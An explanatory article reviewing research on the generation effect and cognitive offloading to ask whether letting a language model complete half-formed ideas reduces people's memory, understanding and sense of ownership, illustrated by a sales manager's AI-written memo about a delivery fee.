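# Does letting AI finish half-formed ideas weaken people's understanding and ownership of them?

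## What it means for a model to finish someone's idea

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes text in reply to a written request. People use language models to look up facts, tidy prose and do whole assignments. They also type the beginning of an idea and let the model supply the rest. Psychological research relevant to this habit began long before language models existed. Psychologists found that people remember material better when they produce it than when they read it (the generation effect). They also studied cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head to reduce mental work. Most experiments with AI users came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Their results matter for human oversight, in which people check an AI system's work and can correct, reject or stop it, because someone who cannot follow an argument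 will have trouble checking it.

### A manager and a delivery fee

Suppose a sales manager at an online shop has seen repeat orders fall and suspects that the £4 delivery fee is driving customers away. The manager asks a model in one line to write this up for Thursday's meeting and gets back a page and a half. The memo gives three causes: the fee appears only at the last step of the checkout, customers have come to expect free delivery from rival shops, and a flat fee adds proportionally more to the price of small orders. It lists evidence to collect, such as the share of shoppers who leave at each step. It recommends free delivery on orders above £30, with a six-week trial in two regions.

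| Part of the memo | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The suspicion that the fee is the problem | Manager |
| The three causes | Model |
| The evidence to collect | Model |
| The £30 threshold and the regional trial | Model |
| The order of the argument and the wording | Model |
| The decision to take it to the meeting | Manager |

Neither of them gave any evidence for the hunch. The manager may also have had reasons they didn't type, perhaps a complaint overheard on the phone, so the reasons in the memo may not be the ones that led to the hunch.

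The manager started with a half-formed idea, meaning a hunch, keyword, outline or partial argument whose reasons and consequences its holder has not yet worked out. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth describes what finishing one can be like. A research plan seems clear until the scientist tries to write it down and finds that the logic fails. What seemed like a problem with the wording turns out to be a gap in the reasoning. Requarth also presents the opposing case, that the benefit may come from putting thoughts into any form someone can inspect. If so, talking to a colleague, or perhaps to an AI system, could help as much as writing alone. The manager's one line, though, put very little of the idea into a form anyone could inspect.

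### Completion and its neighbours

In completion, a person begins an idea and a model supplies the missing reasoning or wording. In delegation, the model does the whole task, including coming up with the first idea. If the manager had asked only why sales were down, the suspicion about the fee would also have come from the model. Editing leaves the argument unchanged, as when the manager writes the memo and the model corrects the grammar. Looking up a fact, such as what a rival charges for delivery, fills a gap that the manager has already found.

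These distinctions blur when the request is short. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) separates generating full drafts, which includes developing the ideas, from converting a user's own material, which preserves the user's ideas, as when keywords are turned into prose. But nobody can turn "delivery fee, customers leaving" into a page and a half without inventing an argument. In *Procedural Collapse*, Kim and Mei (2026) call work such as fixing typos and formatting citations instrumental, because it adds little to the writer's understanding. Constitutive work builds understanding, such as working out an argument by trying to state it or noticing that two claims conflict. In their account, a single request for an essay defending some point hands over the argument, the evidence, the organisation and the sentences together. (They call every such handover "delegation", a broader use of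 the word than the one above.) They base their argument on earlier research on writing and offer it as something to test.

How much of a finished text comes from the person depends heavily on what they typed. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed to judge whether a document's ideas came from a human or an AI, regardless of who wrote the words. The researchers turned human-written documents into increasingly detailed prompts and had a model write a new document from each prompt. The detector classed 95% of the results as AI ideas when the prompt held only the topic, but 7% when it held the full human outline. The largest drop came when the prompts began to include content as well as structure, which suggests that telling a model to "start with the problem, then give causes" contributes little. The detector makes a statistical guess from an outline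 of the text, and no human writer took part in this test, so it doesn't measure what anyone understood or remembered. The manager's prompt, which had one claim and no outline, is close to the topic-only prompts.

What the manager does after the reply also matters. *I am not thinking anymore, just following the path* (2025), a study of people creating stories and characters with AI, uses a scale that runs from accepting everything the AI makes, through modifying its suggestions to fit one's own idea, to using AI only to evaluate that idea. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, gives a similar example from research. A scholar who asks a model for candidate references, then judges each one and searches elsewhere for more, has delegated only a routine chore. Accepting the list as final would also delegate the judgment of which sources count. The manager could likewise investigate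 the three causes or accept them as the answer.

### Retention and understanding

Retention is what a person can recall or recognise after a delay. Recall is the harder test. The manager would have to name the three causes a week after the meeting, without looking at the memo. To show recognition, the manager would only have to pick them out of a longer list.

A person can pass both tests and understand very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* offers the student who memorises a stack of facts from a textbook. Understanding, for the purpose of judging what AI does to it, means being able to explain an idea, draw consequences from it and say what would change if a premise changed. This follows the philosopher Alison Hills, who in *Understanding Why* (2015) treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. People who have it can follow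 someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can reason from the cause to what it explains, and back again, and they can do the same in cases that are similar but not identical. For the manager, those abilities become questions a colleague might ask:

- In your own words, why would a £4 fee lose a customer when a price £4 higher might not?
- If the fee is to blame, at what point in an order should customers be giving up?
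- Why do you blame the fee and not the slower deliveries we have had since spring?
- We are about to charge £4 for returns. What do you expect to happen?
- Suppose customers already see the fee on the first page. How much of your recommendation survives?

A manager with a good memory could answer the opening question by reciting the memo, but the question about returns is much harder to bluff because the memo does not mention returns. Some philosophers object that knowing a correct explanation already requires the abilities Hills lists. Even if they are right, the questions remain a fair test, since people can repeat a correct explanation without knowing that it is correct.

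### Whose idea it is

"Ownership" covers who produced an idea, who feels that it is theirs, and who must answer for it. These are usually the same person, but may not be when a model finishes the idea.

A newspaper dispute in August 2026 shows the difficulty. The *Wall Street Journal* published an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticising the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market. Druckenmiller then confirmed that he had used AI to write it, as Welch (2026) reported in *Billionaire Admits Wall Street Journal Op-Ed Was Written Using AI*. The paper's editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece in a statement quoted by Nover (2026) in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*. Gigot's test was whether an article reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it, and he said nobody could doubt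 that this one was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion". But a genuine opinion is different from an original argument, because people can sincerely hold an opinion whose supporting argument somebody else worked out. There is little public evidence of who produced this argument. Gigot gave no record of the writing process, and although the IdeaLens detector classed the op-ed's ideas as AI-generated, Rajendhran and colleagues caution that its prediction is not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller worked. Druckenmiller is still responsible for the piece, since his name is on it.

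Felt ownership is the sense that an idea or text is one's own, whoever produced it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of chatbots that put small obstacles in the user's way, participants based this sense on more than who typed the words. Some felt that a text was theirs because the idea had started with them. Others considered how much thinking they had done, and one reported less ownership of a response that had "barely involved my thinking". The manager supplied the idea but little of the thinking, so the text would count as the manager's only by the first standard.

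Accountability means having to answer for an idea. The manager becomes accountable when the memo reaches the meeting, whatever the manager feels or understands. Mirończuk argues that this responsibility is only nominal unless the person can understand, justify and defend the particular claims. Mirończuk calls this capacity authorial warrant, and it does not require that the person could have produced the work from scratch. On this view, the manager can present the model's three causes in good conscience if able to defend them.

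### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with a similar design. Researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI, so that differences in ability or motivation should roughly even out between the groups. Then everyone takes a test without AI.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned which students could use AI. Students worked alone or used AI to explain concepts or draft text. All of them then answered five questions without AI, and about a week later they answered ten new questions and wrote another essay, again without AI. These tests measured knowledge and unaided writing. The researchers supplied the topic and the essay question, so no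 student arrived with a half-formed idea of their own.

The unaided test matters because an essay written with AI reflects both the student and the tool. Students who mainly had AI do the work wrote much better essays than the comparison group while they had access to it, but when they wrote alone a week later, their advantage was close to zero. The study assigned access to AI at random, but students chose how to use it, so those who let it draft may have differed from the others to begin with.

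Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the immediate test, against 56.3% for those without. Whether that is a lot depends on how widely scores vary. Researchers therefore report a standardised effect size, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average:

effect size = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation

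Dividing the 6.7-point gap by the standard deviation of about 25 points gives an effect size of 0.27. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average student with AI access ahead of about 61% of the students without it. A week later the gap had shrunk to 5.1 points, but the effect size was again 0.27 because scores on the longer second test were less spread out. Both effect sizes compare students who were allowed to use AI with students who weren't, and about a third of those allowed to use it didn't. For those who did, Contractor and Reyes estimate an immediate effect of 0.40.

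When an outcome can only be right or wrong, researchers often report an odds ratio instead. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 80 correct answers in 100 give odds of 80 to 20, or 4. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants worked on ideas and elaborations with or without AI and later had to identify the source of each. When the person had supplied the idea and the AI had elaborated it, the odds of correctly naming the source of the elaboration were 63% lower than when the person had done both, an odds ratio of 0.37. The share of correct answers falls by less than 63%. If people were right 80% of the time about wholly human work, odds of 4 would fall to about 1.5, or about 60% correct.

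That experiment tests completion directly because it separates starting an idea from finishing it. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a study of people's confidence in their own writing, similarly separates help with ideas from help with sentences. One group had its own ideas and could use ChatGPT only for sentences, with instructions that barred the model from adding content. Another could use it only for ideas and had to write every word. A third could use it for both, and a fourth worked without it. Experiments that simply allow or forbid AI don't distinguish between these kinds of help.

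### Compared with what

An effect size measures the gap between two groups, so it depends on what the comparison group did. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, re-examined 63 comparisons behind a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that had found a large average benefit from ChatGPT of 0.70 standard deviations. Only six comparisons clearly gave both groups the same kind of teaching, the same practice for the test and the same amount of time. Twenty clearly failed at least one of these conditions, and the other 37 came with too little information to judge. In seven cases the ChatGPT group still had ChatGPT during the final test. A typical fault is to let one group solve problems with ChatGPT while the other gets no help, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT made the difference or any help would have. Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues, in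 *ChatGPT in Education*, had already warned that such comparisons can make the results impossible to interpret.

Contractor and Reyes's experiment was well matched, but the students without AI could use Google, Wikipedia and a college library. Their result therefore compares AI with ordinary research on an assigned topic, and we can learn little from it about a person who would otherwise have sat and thought.

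The effect of the AI's help on the manager could depend on what the manager would have done without it. If the manager would have finished the argument alone, having the model finish it may well leave the manager understanding less, because working out the three causes means facing most of the colleague's questions. If the manager would have read the same argument in a book on retailing, there is less to lose, because the reasoning comes from elsewhere in both cases and the memo at least starts from something the manager had noticed. If the manager would have dropped the idea, even a poorly understood memo gives the shop something to test. An experiment in which everyone completes an assigned task can't measure this last gain, because no ideas are abandoned.

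## Why producing an idea yourself makes it easier to remember

The manager will probably remember the hunch about the delivery fee better than the three causes the model supplied. The main reason to expect this is the generation effect, which psychologists have studied for almost fifty years, mostly with lists of words. An important difference from the manager's case is that the people in these experiments finished something somebody else had started.

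### The original experiments

In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) asked whether solid evidence supported the popular belief that people learn better by doing than by reading. They ran five experiments with psychology students at the University of Toronto. Some students saw a card with a word and the first letter of another word, and knew the rule that linked the two. If the rule was "synonym" and the card showed "rapid" and the letter "f", the student would say "fast". Other students saw "rapid" and "fast" and read them out. Everyone said both words aloud once, so the groups differed only in whether they had to come up with the second word.

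The rule and the first letter led nearly everyone to the same word, so both groups had the same list to learn. Without the letter, people might have chosen words that were easy for them to remember, and they might have remembered those words just as well after reading them.

In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 word pairs and then had to pick the second word of each pair from a set of three. Those who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident in their choices. This held whether they had four seconds for each card or took as long as they liked. The advantage also appeared in later experiments when the same students produced some words and read others, when nobody had warned them about a test, and when they had to recall the words without prompts.

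Slamecka and Graf also tested whether producing a word improves memory for the word that prompted it. A student who has to find a rhyme for "save" must pay attention to "save", so producing "cave" might improve memory for both. On a recognition test, students recognised more of the words they had produced than of those they had read, but they didn't recognise more of the prompts. The results for recall were less clear. With the other half of the pair as a reminder, students recalled 68% of the words they had produced and 61% of those they had read. For the prompts, the figures were 53% and 51%. The gap was seven points for the words and two for the prompts, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

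McDaniel and Waddill (1990), in *Generation effects for context words*, found that producing a word helped people recall its prompt when the two words were related in meaning and the produced word was shown as a reminder. It did not help them recognise the prompt. Producing a word therefore seems to strengthen its link with the prompt, though it may do little for memory of the prompt alone.

### How large the effect is

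Hirshman and Bjork (1988) listed studies in which people remembered single words, word pairs and sentences better when they produced them than when they read them, some with delays of up to ten days. They also listed several notable failures to find this effect. Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues (2007), in *The generation effect*, later pooled 445 results from 86 studies and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who produced the material scored higher than about 66% of those who read it.

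In 2020 another team pooled 126 articles and expressed the advantage in percentage points. People remembered about 10 percentage points more of the material they had produced. Someone who would remember 50 words out of 100 after reading them would remember about 60 after producing them. That average includes memory for details such as the colour of a word or where it came from. (Memory for who produced an idea, which *The AI Memory Gap* tested, is a separate question from memory for the idea.)

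Such averages can be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. A common warning sign is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, since a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. The 2020 team found a hint of this pattern, estimating a gain of 14 points for studies with 8 people in each condition and 8 points for studies with 120. When they extrapolated to an infinitely large study, the gain was still 8 points, so selective publication may have inflated the effect but is unlikely to have created it.

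The gain was also about 7 points larger when the test came more than a day later. Memory for produced material held steady over the longer delay, while memory for read material declined. The gain was larger, too, when people did not expect a test, apparently because people who expect one read more carefully. Both findings suggest that reading the memo instead of producing it would put the manager at a greater disadvantage, since the manager has to remember it until Thursday and is unlikely to read it as if revising for an exam. But the findings come from comparing studies that also differed in other ways.

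Memory also depended on generation constraint, meaning how far the cues limit what a person can produce. The word "open", the rule "opposite" and the letters "cl" together allow one answer, while "open" alone allows dozens. People remembered more when they produced words from fewer cues, but only on tests of recall, not recognition. Looser tasks let people choose memorable words, a problem Slamecka and Graf had designed their experiments to avoid. But the 2020 team cite newer experiments in which the advantage of looser tasks remained after researchers controlled for this. Thinking of reasons why customers leave is looser still, so experiments with tightly constrained words may understate what people gain by working out an argument. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in those experiments worked out an argument.

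### Why it might happen

The 2020 team tested several explanations by asking where the gain should be larger or smaller if each were right. The gains below are percentage-point improvements in memory for the words or numbers themselves.

| Explanation | What the team compared | Gain from producing |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Easy tasks | 17.7 |
| | Hard tasks | 17.1 |
| Selective rehearsal | Same people produce and read | 14.4 |
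| | Different people produce and read | 7.3 |
| Meaning activation | Words | 13.3 |
| | Numbers | 20.8 |
| | Nonwords | 0.4 |
| Item-specific and relational processing | Recognition | 14.4 |
| | Recall with a cue | 13.2 |
| | Recall without a cue | 9.5 |

Solving hard anagrams improved memory by almost the same amount as solving easy ones. If producing a word helped memory because it takes effort, the hard ones should have helped more. This is a rough test, because it relied on each experimenter's view of which tasks were hard and had no independent measure of effort. Still, it gives no support to the idea that AI weakens memory simply by making work easier. What people do with the material seems to matter more than how hard they work.

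The memory gain from producing words could be a by-product of the experiment's design. People who produce some words and read others may go over the ones they produced and neglect the rest, which is called selective rehearsal. If this explained the whole gain, the gain should disappear when each person only produces words or only reads them. It fell by half but did not disappear, so the team rejected selective rehearsal as the full explanation, though it may well explain why the gain is larger when people do both.

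According to the meaning-activation theory, producing a word makes it easier to remember because people have to search through what they already know. Someone who needs a rhyme for "sand" beginning with "ba" finds "band", but someone who has to produce the nonword "dand" finds nothing in memory to connect it to. Across the pooled studies, producing nonwords brought no measurable gain. Gardiner and Hampton (1985) refined the theory using pairs of real words. They found the effect for familiar compounds such as "cheesecake" but not for "cheese ketchup", and concluded that the item has to form an integrated unit as well as have meaningful parts.

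The best-supported explanation, which goes back to Hirshman and Bjork, among others, combines two processes. Item-specific processing picks out what is distinctive about an item, while relational processing connects it with other things, such as its prompt or the rest of the list. A person who has to produce "fast" from the prompt "rapid" must use the connection between the words, whereas someone who reads the pair may not notice it. Recognising "fast" in a longer list depends mainly on what is distinctive about it. Recalling it from "rapid" depends on the link between the two words, and recalling a whole list without cues depends more on links among its items.

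Producing words improved performance on all these tests, as the theory predicts. The gain was smallest for recall without a cue, perhaps because someone who produces words one at a time has little reason to connect them. The evidence for this account is indirect, since researchers mostly inferred the kind of processing from the test results rather than measuring it separately.

If this account is right, readers should be able to catch up by processing what they read in the same way. In *Item-specific processing and the generation effect*, Gardiner and Hampton gave people an extra task intended to make them attend to each item individually, and the advantage of producing the items shrank greatly or vanished. A manager who considered what set each of the model's three causes apart from the others might therefore remember them about as well as their own ideas.

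### From words to connected text

The benefit also appears with whole texts, which are closer to a memo than a list of word pairs is. Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, pooled 20 studies with 3,551 participants. People either read a text or reconstructed part of it, typically by filling in missing letters or putting scrambled sentences in order. The text was otherwise the same. Reconstructing it gave an average advantage of 0.41 standard deviations, almost the same as Bertsch and colleagues had found for simpler material. The advantage was no smaller in studies that limited everyone's time, so it is unlikely to come simply from spending longer on the text.

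The benefit is less dependable for texts than for single words, and several studies failed to find it. Schindler and Richter favour the explanation that a task helps when it adds a kind of processing the text doesn't already encourage, either item-specific (attending to details) or relational (connecting ideas). Readers already connect the events in a story because its shape is familiar, so they gain more from a task that draws their attention to details, such as filling in missing letters. Factual texts already draw attention to separate facts and terms, so readers gain more from having to work out how the sentences fit together.

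The results support this for factual texts, where reordering sentences gave an advantage of 0.77 and filling in letters only 0.23. For stories, filling in letters gave the larger advantage, 0.57 compared with 0.36, but that difference could be chance. The manager's memo is a factual text, so on this account the manager would benefit most from working out how the three causes relate to the fee, to each other and to the recommendation, but the model has already put all of that in order.

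There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the 0.41. The advantage was close to zero for texts of more than 900 words, and Bertsch and colleagues had also found very little benefit when people had more than 50 items to learn. However, only 12 results came from texts that long, and length made no clear difference once Schindler and Richter accounted for other features of the studies. The advantage was more than twice as large in studies published up to 2000 as in later ones. One check for selective publication lowered the estimate to 0.28, while another showed no sign of a problem. The advantage had grown with time for words, but it did not for texts, where it was 0.33 after one to two weeks, based on nine results.

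There is also much more evidence about retention than about understanding. Most of the tests measured memory for information stated in the text, and there the advantage was 0.42. Only six results came from tests that required people to draw inferences or grasp a theme that ran through several passages. The advantage there was 0.21, with a margin of error that included zero. Understanding may not follow the same rule as memory, since beginners can learn more from studying a worked example than from attempting the problem themselves. The people in these studies were also restoring a text that somebody else had written, rather than developing an argument of their own.

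### When the person supplies the fragment

In nearly all this research, the experimenter supplies a fragment and the person completes it. Here the manager supplies the fragment, "the delivery fee is driving customers away", and the model completes it. So we can't learn directly from these experiments how much of the memo the manager will remember, but we can make some predictions from the explanations that survived testing.

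They all suggest that the manager should remember the hunch well, because it came from the manager's own knowledge of the shop, means something to the manager, and was almost unconstrained. McDaniel and Waddill's results point to one small disadvantage. When people produce the second half of a pair, it becomes a better reminder of the first. The manager did not produce the causes, so reading one of them a month later, such as "customers expect free delivery", may not bring the hunch to mind as readily.

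For the model's part of the memo, the predictions depend on the theory:

- **Meaning activation.** The manager misses the benefit of searching through personal knowledge for reasons. The loss should be greatest for reasons the manager could have thought of, such as the fee appearing late in the checkout. If the model had used pricing theory that meant nothing to the manager, trying to produce the same terms would have helped little, so there would be less to lose.
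- **Item-specific processing.** The three causes may blur into other plausible ones. Shown a list of eight reasons why online shoppers leave, the manager may struggle to pick out the three in the memo. Close reading should reduce this problem.
- **Relational processing.** The model made the connections between the hunch and the causes, so the manager may remember the hunch and still be unable to get from it to the causes. The route from the causes to the £30 threshold should be harder still to reconstruct.

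Selective attention may further weaken the manager's memory of the reasons the AI supplied. If people favour their own material when it appears alongside somebody else's, the manager may dwell on the hunch and skim the reasons. A manager who had delegated the whole memo would have nothing in it to favour. The difference in how well the hunch and the reasons are remembered should therefore be larger after completion than after full delegation. This doesn't necessarily mean that people remember less overall after completion, because they at least remember the part they started with.

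More hopefully, the manager's own idea could help them remember the model's reasons. Greenwald and Banaji (1989), in *The Self as a Memory System*, came close to testing this. They asked 36 students to name ten college friends and to copy out ten names supplied by other people. The students then wrote sentences, each combining one of the names with a noun chosen by the researchers, such as "candle" or "truck". On a surprise test, they recalled 53% of the nouns they had paired with their friends' names, but only 28% of those paired with the other names. In a second experiment with 73 students, the figures were 65% and 41%.

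So people can remember supplied material much better when they attach it to something they produced. Greenwald and Banaji attribute this to the students easily recalling their friends' names, which then led them to the nouns. But the experiment's implications for the manager are limited, because the students wrote the linking sentences themselves, whereas the model wrote the link between the fee and its three causes. The students also already knew the people they named, while the manager's hunch may be only a few minutes old. The manager would come closer to the students' position by writing a sentence to connect each cause with what prompted the hunch, perhaps the complaint overheard on the phone.

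### A test with ChatGPT

Kazatchkova, Skorburg and Fiacconi (2026) applied the classic comparison to a language model in *How does offloading generative processes to ChatGPT impact learning and memory?*, presented at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's meeting in March 2026. Participants studied random five-letter acronyms, each with a mnemonic, a phrase that makes something easier to remember. For the letters F, R, C, D and T, the mnemonic might be "five red cats dance tonight". Participants made up some of the mnemonics themselves. ChatGPT supplied the others, and participants typed these out, with instructions to study each word before moving on.

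Recognition and cued recall were both significantly worse when ChatGPT supplied the mnemonic. In the first experiment, participants worked at their own pace, so they might have remembered their own mnemonics better because they spent longer on them. The second experiment gave both kinds of mnemonic equal study time, and the disadvantage remained. Typing out ChatGPT's words did not make up for it either. The conference abstract reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so they can't be compared with the 10-point difference found for word lists.

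This is good evidence that the generation effect applies when a language model supplies the material, but it doesn't test completion as the manager used it. The researchers started each item with a random string of letters, so no participant began with a hunch. They tested participants' memory but did not ask them to explain or defend anything.

ChatGPT's mnemonics may also have worked less well partly because nobody had chosen them to fit the person using them. People who make their own mnemonics can discard the ones that don't suit them. In *Selecting effectively contributes to the mnemonic benefits of self-generated cues*, Tullis and Fraundorf (2021) asked people to write as many memory cues as they could for each item and then choose the one they thought would work best. They found that good selection accounts for part of the benefit of making one's own cues. An experiment could separate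 the effect of choosing a mnemonic from the effect of producing it by adding a condition in which ChatGPT offers several and the participant picks one. If choosing removed most of the difference, a manager who asked an AI for ten possible causes and kept the three that matched what customers had been saying might remember them nearly as well as causes worked out alone.

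## What people gain and lose by handing mental work to a tool

The manager had a good reason to let the model finish the memo, since it saved an evening's work. Experiments on the generation effect measure only memory, so they leave out that benefit. Researchers who study cognitive offloading look at both how much a tool helps with the task at hand and what the person can do later without it.

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as physical action that reduces the thinking a task requires. Its examples are tilting your head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone to remind you of an appointment. Typing a request to a language model also fits the definition.

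People offload more when the mental work is hard, and less when the tool is inconvenient to use. Their choice also depends on how good they think their abilities are, and Risko and Gilbert point out that they can misjudge this. *Take a load off*, a paper on remembering information about medicines, cites evidence that they often do. People's beliefs about their memory influence the choice more than their actual memory does. Many underrate their memory and offload more than they need to, while older adults tend to overrate theirs and offload too little. A manager who doubts they can finish an argument may hand it to a tool for the same reason, though those studies didn't look at decisions about whether to work out an argument.

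### Faster now, less remembered later

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured what the same people gained and lost by offloading. Students used a tablet to copy patterns of 12 pictures of everyday objects, and could see only one of the original and their copy at a time. They could memorise several pictures before placing them, or keep switching back to the original. Switching back counts as offloading because the student relies on the screen instead of memory.

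In the first experiment, half of the 172 students had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original. The wait led them to look at it less often, 2.3 times per pattern compared with 3.6 for students with no wait. The students with no wait finished each pattern sooner, in 49 seconds compared with 55 (not counting the waits), and made no more errors. But on a surprise memory test afterward, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right places, compared with 7.1 for the students who had waited. A statistical analysis suggested that most of the waiting students' advantage came from looking back less often, rather than from rehearsing during the two seconds.

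In the second experiment, the patterns had eight pictures and the researchers told half the students that a memory test was coming. Those students looked back less and remembered more. But even among students who knew about the test, offloading weakened memory. Those with no wait placed 5.2 of the eight pictures correctly, compared with 6.3 for those who had to wait.

The third experiment forced some students to offload as much as possible by letting them place only one picture after each look. The table gives the average number of pictures, out of 12, that each group later placed correctly.

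| | Not told about the test | Told about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose how often to look back | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Had to look back for every picture | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Students who had to look back for every picture scored more than twice as high when they knew about the test. The remaining gap between their scores and those of students who could choose could be due to chance, although they still recognised fewer of the pictures. They also took about 45 seconds per pattern instead of 35, so they seem to have used the time saved by offloading to study. For students who could choose, knowing about the test made no clear difference this time.

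A manager who expects questions on Thursday might likewise make up much of the loss by studying the memo. But defending the memo's argument may take more than looking harder at it, which was enough for the students because they only had to remember where pictures went.

### Expecting the information to be there

The best-known work on this subject is *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner. They found that people remembered fewer facts when they believed a computer had saved them than when they believed it had erased them. When people expected to have access to information later, they were also better at remembering where to find it than what it was.

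The paper's reputation suffered in 2018, when a team repeating 21 prominent social science experiments failed to reproduce one of its results. *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists only one replication of the paper, which failed. But the team had repeated only the first of the paper's four experiments, which tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of computers. If they do, people should be slower to name the colour of a word such as "Google", because its meaning distracts them. The team found no reliable sign of this with 234 participants. Sparrow objected that the team had changed the procedure. Researchers in Berlin then revised it to meet the objections and still did not find the effect, as they report in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*.

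Neither team tested memory for saved and erased facts, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to The Hechinger Report, researchers at a 2018 conference described repeated failures to find any difference. A possible explanation, from Schooler and Storm (2021) in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, is that saving a fact seems to weaken people's memory for it only when they trust the computer to keep it. In their first experiment, people remembered deleted facts better than saved ones after a practice round showed them that saving worked, but not after one showed that it was unreliable. A second experiment confirmed the effect of reliable saving across ten topics.

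Kelly and Risko (2022), in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, led people to trust that they could consult a saved list, then took it away. Ninety people typed out lists of 20 words, and during the tests on the first three lists they could look at what they had typed. Nobody could do so for the fourth list, but the researchers warned only half of them before they studied it. Those who weren't warned recalled 24% of the words on that list, compared with 47% for those who were. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 110 new people, the figures were 26% and 43%.

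People who expect to have a list remember less of it partly because they put less effort into learning it. In the first experiment, 40% of them reported using a memory strategy, such as making up a story from the words, compared with 82% of those who had received the warning. Differences in strategy use statistically accounted for 45% of the gap in recall in the first experiment and 37% in the repeat, while study time accounted for 21% and 27%. These shares come from separate analyses and may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. People also reported their strategies after the recall test, when a poor score might have influenced what they said. Kelly and Risko suggest that the surprise of losing the list may itself disrupt recall.

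This need not conflict with the finding that hard anagrams improve memory no more than easy ones, because someone who turns a list into a story connects the words as well as working harder.

People still remember some things without much effort. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2022), in *The gist of it*, ran six similar experiments in which some people studied lists with a theme, such as "nurse, patient, medicine", and others studied the same words shuffled across lists. In the last experiment, expecting to have the list during the test reduced recall from 52% to 23% for shuffled lists, but only from 63% to 41% for themed ones. Expecting to have the list did not reduce the benefit of a theme in any of the six experiments. The researchers conclude that people pick up the general theme almost automatically.

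Relying on the gist can also lead people to remember things that weren't there. The word "doctor", for example, fits the theme but was not on the list. In the last experiment, 44% of people wrongly recalled such a word when they had expected to have the list, compared with 20% when they had known they wouldn't. Three of the six experiments showed a clear increase in these errors. A manager who remembers only the gist of the memo might similarly "remember" a plausible cause that it never mentioned. Offloading may also weaken memory for the gist more than these results suggest, since *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* reports that it also weakens the processing of connections between items.

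### Room for something else

Forgetting what a computer has stored can be useful. In *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, Stone and Storm had 20 students study a list of ten words in a computer file. The students then either saved the file or closed it without saving, and studied a second list. They recalled 43% of the second list when they had saved the first, and 33% when they hadn't.

In two further experiments, saving the first list didn't help students remember the second when they found that they couldn't reopen the saved files, or when the first list had only two words and was easy to keep in mind anyway. Saving probably helps because students who trust the computer stop holding on to the first list, so it interferes less with the second. *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015) reports this work, and *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) reports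 the same benefit in three more experiments.

### Storing a fact and handing over an inference

In all these experiments, people had the information before they offloaded it. A student who saves a word list and opens it later gets the same words back, but the manager who asks a model to explain falling sales gets an inference from the fee to its effects that the manager never made.

Someone who forgets a stored fact can look it up. The manager can look up the memo too, but it doesn't contain an answer to the colleague's question about returns. To attempt one without using the model again, the manager needs to have worked out why a late fee puts customers off, rather than just remember the conclusion.

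A stored fact is also easier to check, because there was an original to compare it with. Even so, when researchers inserted items into people's stored lists in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, people rarely noticed and often came to remember the added items as real. The manager has no original version of the model's argument, so checking it means judging whether its reasons are good.

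Relying on a tool to store facts may still affect reasoning in the long run. Storm, quoted by UC Santa Cruz (2018), argues that people who look things up retrieve less from their own memory and so miss the chance to build "deeper, higher-level learning structures". This is plausible, because people reason with knowledge they have already organised, but it is Storm's interpretation, and none of the experiments above measured it.

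The finding about effort probably applies to inferences too. A manager who expects to be able to ask the model again has little reason to study its argument, just as people who expected to have their lists had little reason to learn them. The benefit of saving is less certain to apply, because it came from setting aside a list that students had already studied, and the manager has no finished argument to set aside. The manager does gain time for other work. Remembering the gist helps least, because the gist of the memo is little more than the hunch the manager started with.

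### When offloading pays

Whether offloading is worthwhile depends on how often the person will need the knowledge again and how often the tool will be there. A simple break-even rule says that offloading pays if:

gain now > n × (1 − p) × (L − U)

Here n is the number of future uses, and p is the chance that the tool is available each time. L is the person's unaided score after learning to do the work, and U is their unaided score after offloading it. Whenever the tool is missing, the person scores L − U points less than if they had learned to do the work. The total expected loss is n(1 − p)(L − U).

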